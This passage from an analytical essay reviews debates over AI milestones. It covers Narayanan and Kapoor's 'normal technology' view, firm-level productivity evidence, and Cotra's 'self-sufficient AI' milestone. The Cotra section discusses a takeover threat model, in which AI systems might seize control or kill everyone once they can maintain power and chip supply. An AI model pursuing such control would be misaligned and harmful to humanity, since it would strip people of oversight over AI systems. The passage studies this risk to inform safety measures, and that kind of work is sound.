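Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might be able to improve itself without limit, and they recommend early-warning systems for this, though they say definitions of AGI don't measure this ability. This concession fits poorly with their claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Their argument is more convincing against "AGI" as a milestone than against all milestones based on ability. Leading AI companies already have safety rules that take effect when a model reaches a specific dangerous ability, whether or not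 anyone calls the model AGI.

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a Misnomer?* questions how normal the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be. In an interview, Narayanan seems to describe company heads leaving most of their big decisions to AI systems. The post argues that such systems would be AGI or very close to it. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor may disagree with their opponents more about how fast and independently people will let AI act than about what it will be able to do.

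### Evidence from firms and workers

So far, AI has had much clearer effects on particular tasks than on whole companies or economies. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply that employment would fall by about 0.6 percent.

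Research in Denmark also found very little effect on the labor market, although its data end in early 2024. On Upwork, by contrast, most categories of work shrank in 2025. Replacing a freelancer with AI on a small contract requires no reorganization, so it is much easier than replacing a department in a large firm.

Experiments on individual tasks give mixed results. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did considerably worse on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with the AI tools of early 2025, though they thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

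METR's trial is a reason to be cautious about newer reports of large gains. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. On a more objective measure, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That shows heavy use of AI, though eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as valuable. The increase also supports Cotra's view that AI companies will automate their own work before other industries do.

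This evidence counts strongly against any claim that AI has already transformed the economy, whatever one calls the latest models. It is weaker evidence about how fast a transformation would be. Sarma and colleagues describe the "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend years reorganizing around a new technology before the benefits appear in the statistics. We would expect small effects today if AI is going to spread slowly, but also if it is at the bottom of a J-curve. Most of the three years the executives considered also came before the current models.

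The executives' forecast is a better test because it works out to less than half a percent of extra productivity a year. Much larger gains by 2029 would be evidence against slow diffusion. Gains close to the forecast would support Narayanan and Kapoor, but only for AI about as capable as what companies can buy in those years. Nobody can yet observe how quickly businesses would adopt a system that could manage its own rollout.

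### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines its milestone by what AI systems would have to do to keep copying themselves after every human had died. Cotra avoids phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" because she thinks they lose readers' attention and mean different things to different people.

The AI systems would have to run robots that repair power plants and data centers. At first they might create more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. Once those improvements ran out, they would need to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new power sources. They would also have to cope with shortages, pollution and solar storms.

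Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before being able to maintain their own power supply would destroy themselves too. But AI systems might take control while still depending on people for physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures.

The milestone also avoids the problem that paid work shifts toward whatever machines can't do. Second Thoughts runs into this problem when it considers measuring AI by the share of requested improvements to open-source software that AI can make, because the requests AI can handle soon disappear from the list. But AI systems would still need chips and electricity after learning to produce them.

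Nobody can directly test whether AI meets this definition. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while people still do a few jobs. During that period, it may be unclear whether the systems could manage without those people.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will reach this milestone, and their disagreement has little to do with the word "AGI". Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss the shortcomings of humanoid robots, companies' incentives, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but can't easily write down.
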